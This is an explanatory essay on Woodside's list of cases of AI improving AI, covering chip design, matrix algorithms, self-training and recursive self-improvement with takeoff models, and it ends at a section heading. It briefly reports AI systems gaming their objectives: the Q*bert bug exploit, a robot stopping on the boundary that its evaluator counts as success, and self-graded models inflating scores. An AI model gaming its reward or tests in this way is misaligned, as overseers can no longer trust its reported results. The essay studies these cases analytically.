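# Thomas Woodside's "Examples of AI Improving AI" and the use of evidence lists in AI safety

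## What the list is, how it was compiled and what it was for

*Examples of AI Improving AI* (2023) is Thomas Woodside's public list of published cases in which AI systems helped build better AI systems. Woodside, who posts on the discussion site LessWrong as ThomasW, worked at the Center for AI Safety from its founding. The Center is a non-profit that does research and outreach on the risks of AI. He started the list in July 2022 with a LessWrong post and a spreadsheet. By 2 October 2023, when he last updated it, the list had 39 entries and its own website.

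"Examples of AI Improving AI" is an evidence list, a public, sourced collection of real cases of one phenomenon, kept so that other people can cite them in argument. Woodside's list covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to make better AI, which is then better at making further improvements. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

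*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self-improvement" in a loose, purely structural sense, to mean that AI research produces AI that then speeds up AI research, regardless of which system improves which. The term can also suggest a single program rewriting its own code, but that narrower meaning would exclude many of Woodside's cases, in which one system improves a different one or the chips that other systems run on.

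People who take the process seriously disagree about its pace. They call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the takeoff, and describe it as fast (or hard) if it is abrupt and slow (or soft) if it takes years. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He estimates that, even without sudden jumps in progress, takeoff has about a 15% chance of taking less than a year and about a 60% chance of taking less than five. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how continuous progress can still be fast by comparing it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep.

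### From seven examples to thirty-nine

Woodside opened the July 2022 post, *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, with the sentence "Recursive self-improvement is already here." He objected that people still talked about preparing for when self-improvement "kicks in", as if it had not begun. He credited Eric Drexler, Jack Clark and Yann LeCun with having made similar points. He then gave seven examples, three from 2016, two from 2021 and two from 2022. They ranged from programs that learn games by playing against themselves to neural networks that design circuits for the chips that neural networks run on. Woodside acknowledged that all of them relied on people to make them work. He expected the number of examples to grow and put them in a spreadsheet to keep track.

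Woodside published the second version, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, on 30 December 2022, again on LessWrong. It lists eleven papers and company reports from that year, dated from 17 March to 20 December. Two of them, NVIDIA's circuit designs and Google's work on compilers (the programs that turn code into machine instructions), had already appeared in the July list of seven. Woodside wrote the post quickly and added only two remarks. He said that researchers now commonly used the output of language models to improve language models, and that a surprising share of the work came from Google, as distinct from its sister laboratory DeepMind. Google contributed to five of the eleven entries and DeepMind to one.

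Only the website dates from 2023. It lists thirteen contributors besides Woodside, and its introduction is more guarded than the July post's. Woodside removed the announcement that self-improvement has arrived. He instead puts "recursive self-improvement" in quotation marks and reports that some writers, including Nick Bostrom and Joseph Carlsmith, have warned that it could take AI beyond human control if scaled up.

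In 2023, one person with help from colleagues could still hope to sample, paper by paper, how AI was being used to improve AI. The practice has long since become too extensive for such a list. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now assist with major parts of AI research and development or carry them out alone, and staff at leading companies delegate core research tasks to teams of these systems.

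### How a case got onto the list

Each example on Woodside's list had to involve an AI system improving itself, another machine-learning system, or an input to such systems, such as hardware. He set no minimum size for the improvement, and the improved system did not have to improve anything else.

Woodside also included cases where the benefit to AI was a guess. Google had found that a code-completion tool made its engineers more productive, and he included the finding because some of those engineers were "presumably working in AI". He included the compiler paper too, while admitting that its link to AI progress was less obvious. This policy is sensible for someone trying to catch a trend early, but it means the table can list work that bears directly on AI progress alongside work that is two or three steps removed from it.

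Both posts and the website invited readers to submit examples, and Woodside credited whoever first brought a paper to his attention. He described no formal review of submissions. Of the eleven items in the December post, Woodside found four, and six other people supplied the remaining seven. Of the website's ten newest entries, three came from Zach Stein-Perlman, two from Woodside, and one each from Aidan O'Gara, Fred Zhang and Andy Zou, while two list no submitter. At least five of the thirteen contributors (Jun Shern Chan, Dan Hendrycks, Nathaniel Li, Mantas Mazeika and Zou) also wrote research papers with Woodside, so the list partly reflects what one circle of colleagues read.

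Each entry on the website fills up to seven columns: an ID number, a one-line description, the source, the publication date, the paper's authors, their affiliations and the submitter. Number 38, for example, describes a method in which language models generate prompts for language models using a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects variants. Fernando and others at DeepMind published it on 28 September 2023, and Stein-Perlman submitted it. The table lists the newest papers first, but the ID numbers seem to follow the order in which Woodside added them. For example, number 39, a DeepMind paper from June 2023, is three months older than number 38.

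The list has no columns for how large the improvement was, whether anyone used the method, or how much of the work people still did, so readers have to look these up in the papers.

Woodside warned on the website that the table was not exhaustive, because such cases can turn up in many branches of AI and he and his contributors had not been able to review all recent papers. A commenter on the December post pointed out that published papers are only a fraction of what is going on and probably lag behind it.

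### The model: Krakovna's list of specification gaming

Woodside took the format from Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, who published *Specification gaming examples in AI* in April 2018. *Specification gaming* (2020), by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case on the list, an agent playing the video game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and earned it millions of points. Krakovna included only clear hacks, not solutions that were merely poor.

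Krakovna later reviewed the list's reception, which had surprised her. The list had 30 examples at launch, and readers had since contributed 20 more through a form. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it. Other people, including Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, had already done the hard part by finding and summarising most of the early cases. Krakovna put them into a common format, tightened some of the summaries and checked that each case met the definition.

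She credited the list's wide adoption to five properties: it was fun, standardized, up-to-date, comprehensive and collaborative. People liked reading about AI systems that cheat, and posted their favourites on Twitter. A spreadsheet was easier to refer to than examples scattered over several blogs. Contributions from readers kept it current and gave the contributors a sense of ownership. Woodside's list is also standardized and collaborative, and it was up to date until October 2023. It is not presented as comprehensive, and its table of papers on compilers and prompts is not much fun to read.

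Krakovna also explained why fifty examples persuade people who are not persuaded by one. Someone who hears of a single case tends to answer that the designers could just close that loophole, since each loophole looks obvious in hindsight. After seeing fifty, the same person can see that closing them one at a time will not scale and that the problem needs a general solution. One reader valued the list because, before it existed, they often had to make up an example mid-conversation, and their point was weaker because they were not sure anything like it had ever happened. Another reader enjoyed the examples but declined to rate the list as important, since it seemed obvious that AI systems would behave this way.

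The argument for collecting many cases may not apply to Woodside's subject. Fifty cases of specification gaming rebut the objection that each fault has an easy fix. A sceptic about self-improvement is more likely to object that the gains are small or that people still do the real work, and more cases of the same kind would not rebut either objection.

### What Woodside wanted it for

Krakovna welcomed the new list in the comments under the July 2022 post. She shared it with DeepMind's safety community, tweeted about it to attract more examples, and suggested three uses for it: outreach, for instance to convince sceptics that recursive self-improvement is real; forecasting AI progress; and devising specific strategies to slow that progress. She asked Woodside whether he intended it mainly for outreach or for forecasting and governance.

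Woodside answered that the list was mainly for forecasting. The relevant work was spread across research areas that have little to do with one another, so he doubted that the AI safety community would keep track of it by default, and he thought the community should know how it was progressing. Outreach was a lesser aim, directed at people who already cared about AI risk. He did not want the list to encourage anyone to work on self-improvement by showing that it was possible, and he did not mention slowing progress down.

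For outreach, the cases only need to be real. To infer a trend from the list, a forecaster also needs to know that the search was about equally thorough each year, and there is no guarantee of that when the list depends on volunteers. More entries for 2023 than for 2021 might mean more self-improvement, or just more people sending in papers.

Krakovna and Woodside then discussed the worry about encouragement. Krakovna did not think the list was a significant infohazard (information that can do harm simply by spreading), since the examples were already well known, but she agreed that caution was sensible. Her tweet had attracted little notice, and she offered to delete it. She also thought the list might nudge some researchers toward AI safety who had stayed out of the field because they thought advanced AI was far off. Woodside saw no need to delete anything, since the examples were all public.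 He worried instead that someone might show the list to a good machine-learning researcher who was busy applying the technology in another field, and say "look at this, AGI soon". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across all intellectual work.) The researcher might then switch to making AI more capable.

### Who used it

Much of the documented use of the list is in conversation. One reader of the December post thanked Woodside and planned to use it as a reference the next time they told people about real examples of AI improving AI. LessWrong displays eleven links to the post, and seven of them come from comments, where somebody needed a source during a discussion.

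Davidson's post on takeoff accounts for two more of the eleven because it appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement. The link is probably in a footnote where Davidson gives reasons to expect AI research to be automated before the rest of the economy, including that AI "is already helping with AI R&D". If so, the list supports a passing remark. Davidson's model uses estimates of computing power, spending and the share of tasks that AI can perform, not the number of cases Woodside had found.

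Woodside also promoted the list himself. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion could start gradually, with researchers handing small tasks to models such as GPT-4 and each new generation taking on more. Woodside commented on the essay with a link to the list's website, where he had collected examples of the kind of thing she described. Her readers on the EA Forum were similar to the audience he had named to Krakovna a year earlier.

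The website reached a much wider audience through *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a short consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and 22 other researchers, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Bengio and colleagues write that progress in AI speeds up further progress, through assistants that automate programming, data collection and chip design. They cite separate sources for each activity, and Woodside's website for the statement that people use the assistants to improve AI systems further. They kept the citation in the revised version that *Science* published in May 2024. Like Davidson, they cite the list to show that people use AI to improve AI, and take no number or trend from it.

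Ten of the eleven links to the December post date from its first four months, and the other is a comment from December 2025. Some later readers may have gone to the website instead, but Krakovna's older list has kept its readers better, and new LessWrong posts were linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI* as late as July 2026.

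## How AI improves AI in the listed cases

In the eleven papers listed in *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, AI helps AI development in four ways. Six of the papers concern training data and feedback.

| Channel | Entries from 2022 |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Google: choosing designs for AI chips (March). NVIDIA: arithmetic circuits (July) |
| Algorithms and compilers | Google: compiler optimization (July). DeepMind: matrix multiplication (October) |
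| Code writing | Google: code completion (July) |
| Training data and feedback | Google and Stanford: fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning (March). OpenAI: models that help people find flaws in other models (June). Microsoft and MIT: model-written programming puzzles (July). Google and the University of Illinois (UIUC): majority voting (September). Anthropic: AI feedback (December). Several universities: Self-Instruct (December) |

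The ten newest entries on the website date from March to September 2023, and none of them concerns hardware. Three use language models to write or refine prompts, two generate training data, two automate experiments or the design of neural networks, and three have a model criticise, debug or choose between outputs. The lack of hardware entries probably has more to do with who can do the work than with any decline in AI-assisted chip design. Anyone with access to a language model can test a new prompting method in a few weeks, but a chip takes years and its maker publishes little about it.

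### Hardware

When a chip adds two numbers, the carry into each column depends on all the columns to its right. Adders on modern chips work out these carries with a network of small steps called a prefix graph, which designers can arrange in an enormous number of ways. Broadly, a network with more nodes is faster but takes up more of the chip.

*PrefixRL* (2022), from NVIDIA, searches for good arrangements by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The state is a grid that records which nodes are present, and each action adds or removes a node. The software then repairs the graph so that it still adds correctly, turns it into a circuit, runs the circuit through an ordinary design tool and measures its area and delay. The reward is the improvement in area and delay, with a weight that sets their relative importance. NVIDIA trained separate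 agents with different weights to find the smallest circuit at each speed.

The resulting 64-bit adders took up to 30.2% less area than existing designs with the same delay, and the 32-bit adders took up to 16.0% less. NVIDIA also reported in a company article, *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial design tool with the same delay. Each 64-bit adder took about 35 seconds to synthesize, and training took more than 32,000 GPU hours.

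Woodside credits the method with nearly 13,000 circuits in NVIDIA's newest GPUs. NVIDIA calls these "instances", and a chip can contain the same adder thousands of times, so we can't tell from this figure how many different circuits the AI designed. A 25% smaller adder also doesn't make the whole GPU 25% smaller, and NVIDIA gave no figure for the gain to the whole chip.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

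A better-known hardware case came too early to be included in the December post. In June 2021 Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* on floorplanning, the step in which engineers decide where a chip's large components, called macros, should go. Their agent places the macros one at a time on a grid. After placing them all, it receives a reward based on a "proxy cost", which combines estimates of wire length, density and congestion. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that the method, later named AlphaChip, learns inefficiently from its trials. Google reported that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

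Critics asked whether Google's method did better than older software. Researchers at Google argued in a 2022 study, which the company declined to publish, that simulated annealing did better. Annealing is a decades-old method that tries random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. At the University of California, San Diego, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Google's method and found no advantage over existing tools. Markov (2023) drew on both studies in *The False Dawn* to argue that Google's method lagged behind human designers, annealing and commercial software.

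Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the San Diego team had not tested the published method. The team had skipped pre-training, in which the agent practises on other chip blocks before it sees the test block. On one processor, Google's agent without pre-training had needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained agent produced in six. The San Diego team had also stopped training too early, tested on older chip technology, and used 26 processes to gather experience instead of Google's 512. Goldie and colleagues also pointed to use in production, with 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips (TPUs), 15 in another and 25 in a third. In a blind internal comparison on 20 TPU blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied.

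*Nature* began investigating the paper in September 2023 and published an addendum a year later, but did not retract it. The San Diego team then reran its tests, taking most of Google's objections into account, and published the results in 2025 as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. This time the team started from Google's own pre-trained model, doubled the suggested number of training rounds, used 256 experience-gathering processes and added test cases in 7-nanometre technology.

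Annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine test cases and a lower proxy cost in six. In six cases, AlphaChip did better on total negative slack, which measures how badly a circuit misses its timing targets. A commercial program produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in all nine. On one design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting each GPU as ten CPUs, while annealing used about 900. The team also found that the proxy cost was only weakly related to the quality of the finished chip, which is a problem for the method because the agent learns only from the proxy cost.

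Several people in the dispute have a stake in the outcome. Kahng helped write one of the older programs Google used for comparison, Markov has worked for a company that sells competing tools, and Goldie and colleagues were defending their own paper. But the San Diego team has published its test cases and scripts, while Google's TPU designs remain secret. As of November 2025, the team knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that people could not call the claims wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Google still has not published any.

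The evidence from public test cases favours the critics, and for TPUs there is only Google's account. Nobody disputes that an AI system laid out parts of chips that run AI. But if annealing would have produced equally good layouts, using AI for this task added little to AI progress.

Companies have since turned to general-purpose language models for chip design. In November 2026, OpenAI described how its models had optimized circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. But much of chip design remains to be automated. On a chip-design benchmark that NVIDIA and the startup ChipAgents released in 2026, the best agent scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

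### Algorithms and compilers

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In October 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, which searches for multiplication methods by playing a single-player game. The game starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers representing the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple piece, and the resulting method uses as many multiplications as the moves it took to reduce the array to zeros.

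Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications with the method taught in school. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49, and AlphaTensor found one that takes 47. AlphaTensor's method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, so it does not speed up ordinary neural networks. DeepMind got a more practical result by rewarding AlphaTensor for measured speed on a particular chip. It reported that the resulting methods multiplied large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual ones on the same hardware.

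AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, is more general. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each variant, and the best variants become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm needs. In Gemini's own training, it made one kernel, a small program that a chip runs over and over, 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

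A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time. If that saves 1% of total training time, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than 5%. Saving 1% of a large training run is still worthwhile, and AlphaEvolve can be applied to other components. *From AGI to ASI* also credits it with optimizing circuits for production chips, so it belongs to the hardware channel as well.

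In August 2026, OpenAI reported that AI-written code for Jalapeño ran selected parts of a language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. It noted that these figures do not apply to the full model.

In the compiler entry, Google trained neural networks to make some of a compiler's choices. Woodside listed it because PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, relied on an earlier version of the same compiler.

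### Code writing

The code-writing entry has the largest sample. Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022), in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, studied more than 10,000 Google developers over three months, across eight programming languages. A fairly small language model, with about half a billion parameters, suggested ways to complete each line as the developer typed. For some languages, conventional software then filtered out suggestions that would not compile. In Go, about 8% of suggestions had compilation errors, and the filter caught 80% of them.

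Developers who saw the suggestions spent 6% less time between builds and tests than a control group did. Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported this result at a 90% confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95%. Developers accepted 25% to 34% of suggestions, and accepted suggestions made up about 3% of new code, measured in characters.

Woodside could only presume that some of the developers worked on AI, so it is unknown how much of this benefited AI. The 6% saving also applies only to iteration time, and developers spend part of their week on design, review and meetings.

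These figures soon became outdated. Google Research's *AI in software engineering at Google* later reported an acceptance rate of 37% and said that AI assistance helped complete 50% of code characters. *How much does AI impact development speed*, a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers, estimated that AI features cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, so readers no longer have to assume that these tools are used in AI work.

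### Training data and feedback

The September 2022 paper from Google and UIUC is the clearest example of a model learning from its own output. Jiaxin Huang and colleagues gave PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, a set of questions without their answers. They had PaLM reason through each question 32 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differed, and treated the most common final answer as correct. They then fine-tuned PaLM (trained it further) on only the chains of reasoning that led to that answer.

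After fine-tuning, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1% when its answers were chosen by majority vote over many attempts. With a single attempt per problem, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, almost matching the original model's accuracy with voting. Much of the gain therefore came from teaching PaLM to reach in a single attempt answers that it could already produce with majority voting.

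The method works because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so correct attempts agree with each other more often than mistaken ones do. But if a model makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote selects that mistake and training reinforces it. The March paper from Google and Stanford guarded against this by keeping only reasoning that reached the correct answer, which required an answer key.

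Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to generate its own training data. Researchers gave the model a set of 175 tasks written by people and had it produce tens of thousands more, with answers. They filtered out poor and repetitive examples and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rest, which made it much better at following instructions. Anthropic's paper used a model in place of some of the people who rate a model's answers. The model criticised and revised its own answers according to a short list of principles written by people, and then judged which of two answers was less harmful. Anthropic used those judgements as the reward for further training.

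Whether such training helps depends mostly on how well the output can be checked. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not. A model that grades itself can learn to score well without improving, or its answers can become less varied. Models can also collapse when each generation trains on unfiltered output from the one before. Rare material drops out first, and then errors accumulate.

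Chen and colleagues also separate methods that change a model from those that only change its answers. Several of the website's 2023 entries belong to the second kind. In number 26, for example, a language model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. The user may get a better answer, but the model stays the same, so nothing carries over to the next question. Later work found that without outside feedback, language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Newer systems nearly always use an external check, such as running the code.

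In 2022, Woodside noticed a trend of using model output to improve models, and it has continued. The survey includes 340 papers on models that generate their own training data or rewards, and 69% of those appeared in 2026.

### A four-way division

Channels group the cases by what the AI works on. In September 2023, an EA Forum commenter named Gavin instead sorted them by how much of the research the AI takes over. He distinguished AI that optimizes the inputs to AI, AI that aids researchers, AI that replaces parts of research, and direct recursion, in which a system improves itself. He was answering *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?*, a question from someone compiling evidence on AI risk with the research group AI Impacts.

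PrefixRL, the floorplanning work, AlphaTensor and the compiler paper all optimize inputs to AI development. Gavin also mentioned chip design in this category, but called the improvements "supposed". Self-Instruct and Anthropic's AI feedback belong in it too, because they make training data cheaper. Code completion aids researchers, and so does OpenAI's use of models to help people find flaws in other models. Two of the website's entries replace parts of research. Number 32 automates machine-learning experiments, and number 30 uses GPT-4 to search for neural network designs.

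The remaining category, direct recursion, includes the majority-voting paper and number 39, in which DeepMind repeatedly retrained a model on data it had generated. Gavin was unimpressed by this category. He thought the most striking case was self-play, in which a program such as AlphaGo learns by playing against itself, but noted that it had not generalized beyond its domain. He thought it was unclear how much fine-tuning models on their own output mattered in practice. AlphaEvolve, which came two years later, fits several categories. It optimizes an input to AI and does work that engineers used to do. It is also a modest case of direct recursion, because it runs on Gemini and shortened Gemini's training.

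## Whether the cases show recursive self-improvement

In *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, Woodside claimed that recursive self-improvement was "already here", but argued that people are slow and that their involvement was for now preventing a "foom", the field's slang for sudden, runaway improvement. He still saw the small cases of 2022 as the beginning of the same process, because the start of exponential growth often feels underwhelming.

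A stricter view reserves the term for cases in which the process of improvement itself gets better. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, separate product claims from process claims. A product claim is that the final system is better than the one it started from. Process claims concern how the system is improved. One such claim, which they call distinctively recursive, is that the improver (the part of the system that proposes changes) has become better at its job. Most of Woodside's cases do not quite meet that standard. Google's PaLM got better at school mathematics by training on the answers it gave most often, but its score does not show whether the new PaLM was also better at producing training data for the next version.

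This is partly a quarrel about words, and Woodside's loose usage is defensible. But people who worry about recursive self-improvement are mostly worried about a runaway, and the argument for a runaway has four premises:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. Better AI helps more.
3. The loop can run with little human input.
4. Returns are high enough for progress to accelerate.

Woodside's list is good evidence that AI helps with AI research, but showing recursive self-improvement also requires measurements that a list of successes does not contain.

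### What a collection of successes can support

One sound case is enough to establish that AI helps with AI research, because the claim doesn't specify how often or how much it helps. If half of Woodside's entries turned out to be as doubtful as the chip layouts, the other half would still be enough to support the claim.

The list gives much weaker support for claims about frequency. Woodside collected papers and company reports about methods that worked, not ones that failed. A team that trained a model on data written by a language model and got a worse model had little reason to publish. His 39 successes might have come from sixty attempts or six thousand. Companies also keep some of their work secret, which biases the count in the opposite direction, so we can't tell whether the list overstates or understates how useful AI was to AI research.

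A rising number of cases is also unreliable evidence of recursive self-improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched the preprint server arXiv for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants of the phrase. They found 18 records posted in August 2026, 51 in September and 55 in the first seventeen days of October. Researchers probably took up a fashionable label, since AI is unlikely to have become three times as good at improving AI within a few weeks. Woodside's list could have grown for a similar reason.

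Selection can also produce apparent successes within a single experiment. Suppose a program scores a starting system on a noisy benchmark, tries 99 changes that have no real effect, and keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original by luck, the second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on down to one in a hundred. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add these chances and calculate that the program will accept about 4.2 "improvements" on average. With normally distributed noise, the reported score will rise by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, but the average gain on a fresh test will be zero.

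The calculation assumes that the errors in the scores are independent. In real experiments, researchers often test the versions on the same questions, so the errors are partly shared. If they were fully shared, the program would accept no changes. Still, a log of accepted changes is weak evidence of improvement unless somebody has tested the final system on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

### Whether better AI is a better improver

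Watching whether one system's gains grow over several rounds is not a reliable test of recursive self-improvement, because the improver and the system it works on change together. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, systems A and B both score zero, but any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. Someone who sees an early improver work on A and a later one work on B will think the later one is eight times as good, even though the two are equally good. It is just as easy to underrate a later improver, because a system close to the top score has little left to gain, however good its improver has become.

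A swap test avoids both mistakes. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Zihan Tan and colleagues did this in 2026 with a system called MetaRSI. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

That is direct evidence that a better improver can help more, though on a small scale. The tasks were coding problems and science questions with definite answers, and the test compared only two improvers. To show that the advantage compounds, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the gap widens.

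Other swap tests have been less clear. In a test of AIDE², an AI research agent, its developers compared an agent the system had discovered with one people had engineered, using three runs of each. The two finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive. In STOP, a 2023 system that rewrites its own improvement program, the rewritten program helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or on Mixtral. This roughly fits the idea that more capable models make better improvers, but three models provide little evidence.

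Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often researchers run such tests. Their search found 173 records up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 were studies that had run a loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement, and in 90 of those the researchers described their own system as recursive self-improvement.

| What the studies reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Tested the final system on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
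| Ran the full loop at least twice and independently tested the results | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Ran a swap test with matched budgets, among studies claiming a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Testing on fresh tasks can make a large difference to the measured improvement. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent, went from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on. It also improved on two benchmarks outside that set, by 10.0 and 13.3 points, but each gain was less than a third of its gain on those 60 tasks.

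In 23 of the 26 studies where researchers claimed a better improver, they made some comparison related to the question, and the new method did better in 22 of those. Seven of the studies compared an improver that could change with one that stayed frozen for the whole run. This is a reasonable test of whether letting the improver change is worthwhile, but the two runs soon have different systems to work on, so a difference in the results need not come from a difference in the improvers.

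The audit has its own weaknesses. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed every code. A human coder then independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. Among the self-described recursive systems in this sample, 45% had used fresh test tasks, so the 60% in the table is probably too high. The share with tested reruns was 14% rather than 22%, but the sample is so small that the difference could be chance. The figure of 4 in 26 is more reliable, because an independent coder who had not seen the earlier codes went through all of those studies.

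The search also missed work that does not use the search phrase, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng counted a test as absent if the paper did not report it. They found that few studies include an experiment that would show whether the improver got better, but they do not conclude that the loops fail.

The audit's comparison set of 20 well-known papers, which another survey had chosen as representative, includes three works on Woodside's list: STaR (the March 2022 paper from Google and Stanford), Self-Instruct, and Promptbreeder (number 38 on the website). Self-Instruct and Promptbreeder had fresh test tasks, and STaR had them only in part. None of the three reported testing reruns of the whole loop or doing a swap test. Promptbreeder came closest, because it evolves the instructions it uses to rewrite prompts, and the paper compares it with a version in which those instructions stayed fixed. A paper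 that claims only a better model doesn't need a swap test, but anyone who cites it as an example of recursive self-improvement is claiming more than the experiment tested.

### How much people still do

To show that a loop can run with little human input, researchers would need to record the hours people spent, the repairs they made and the decisions they took. Even loops that look automatic can need a lot of human work. Jiaming Wang ran a robot through 123 rounds of automated skill discovery and reported roughly two human repairs to the surrounding software for every skill change the loop accepted. Each accepted change had to pass several tests, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary that the evaluation program counted as reaching the object.

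It is less clear that people must leave the loop before AI progress can feed on itself. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models a whole research operation, including its staff, and asks what fraction of each improvement in AI carries through to the next system. He calls this fraction operational closure. It can be high in a laboratory full of people if they check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous laboratory if most of its output fails evaluation.

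So the premise about human input may be stronger than the argument needs. Woodside was still right that slow human work slows the process. In Burtsev's model, faster research can strengthen a self-amplifying loop only up to a point. After that, the limit is how long an improvement takes to appear in a successor system, which can include time for human review.

### When returns are high enough

AI research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. AI progress accelerates if the amount of research that AI can do grows fast enough to outweigh this difficulty. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains this with a toy model.

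Suppose AI has fully automated AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. The chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes three times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
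|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. In one, each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the one before, so the doublings take longer and longer, and progress fizzles. In the other, each takes less than twice as much, so the doublings come faster and faster. Mathematically, infinitely many would fit into the first eight months, though physical limits would prevent this.

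Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times AI software doubles in capability for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For computer vision, the research group Epoch put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

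Most of these estimates of r are above 1, and Forethought concludes that the condition probably holds. A reader might fairly give the figures limited weight, since the range for computer vision extends both below and above 1. The vision estimate also uses the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort, and it measures the computing power needed to train systems, whereas the toy model is about the computing power needed to run them. Even if r is above 1, two bottlenecks could hold progress back. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments AI researchers can run, and training a new model can take months. Forethought expects more efficient software to shorten both experiments and training, but thinks the bottlenecks would still slow progress.

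Progress could still be fast if r fell below the threshold. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing.

Woodside's list can't be used to estimate r, because estimating r requires knowing the total research effort and the total progress over some period, and the entries don't include either.

A commenter on Woodside's July 2022 post suggested the word "subcritical" for the self-improvement that existed then, with a similar threshold in mind. Burtsev formalizes the idea as R = χa/σ, where a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the operational closure, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if R is below 1, the effect dies away. R can fall back below 1 as a line of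 research nears its limits.

Burtsev's model offers some support for Woodside's broad criteria for including examples, because improvements that spread between organisations can make AI research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is. A Google compiler that speeds up everyone's neural networks would contribute to this, even if Google's own research gained little from it.

### Whether a quiet start favours slow takeoff

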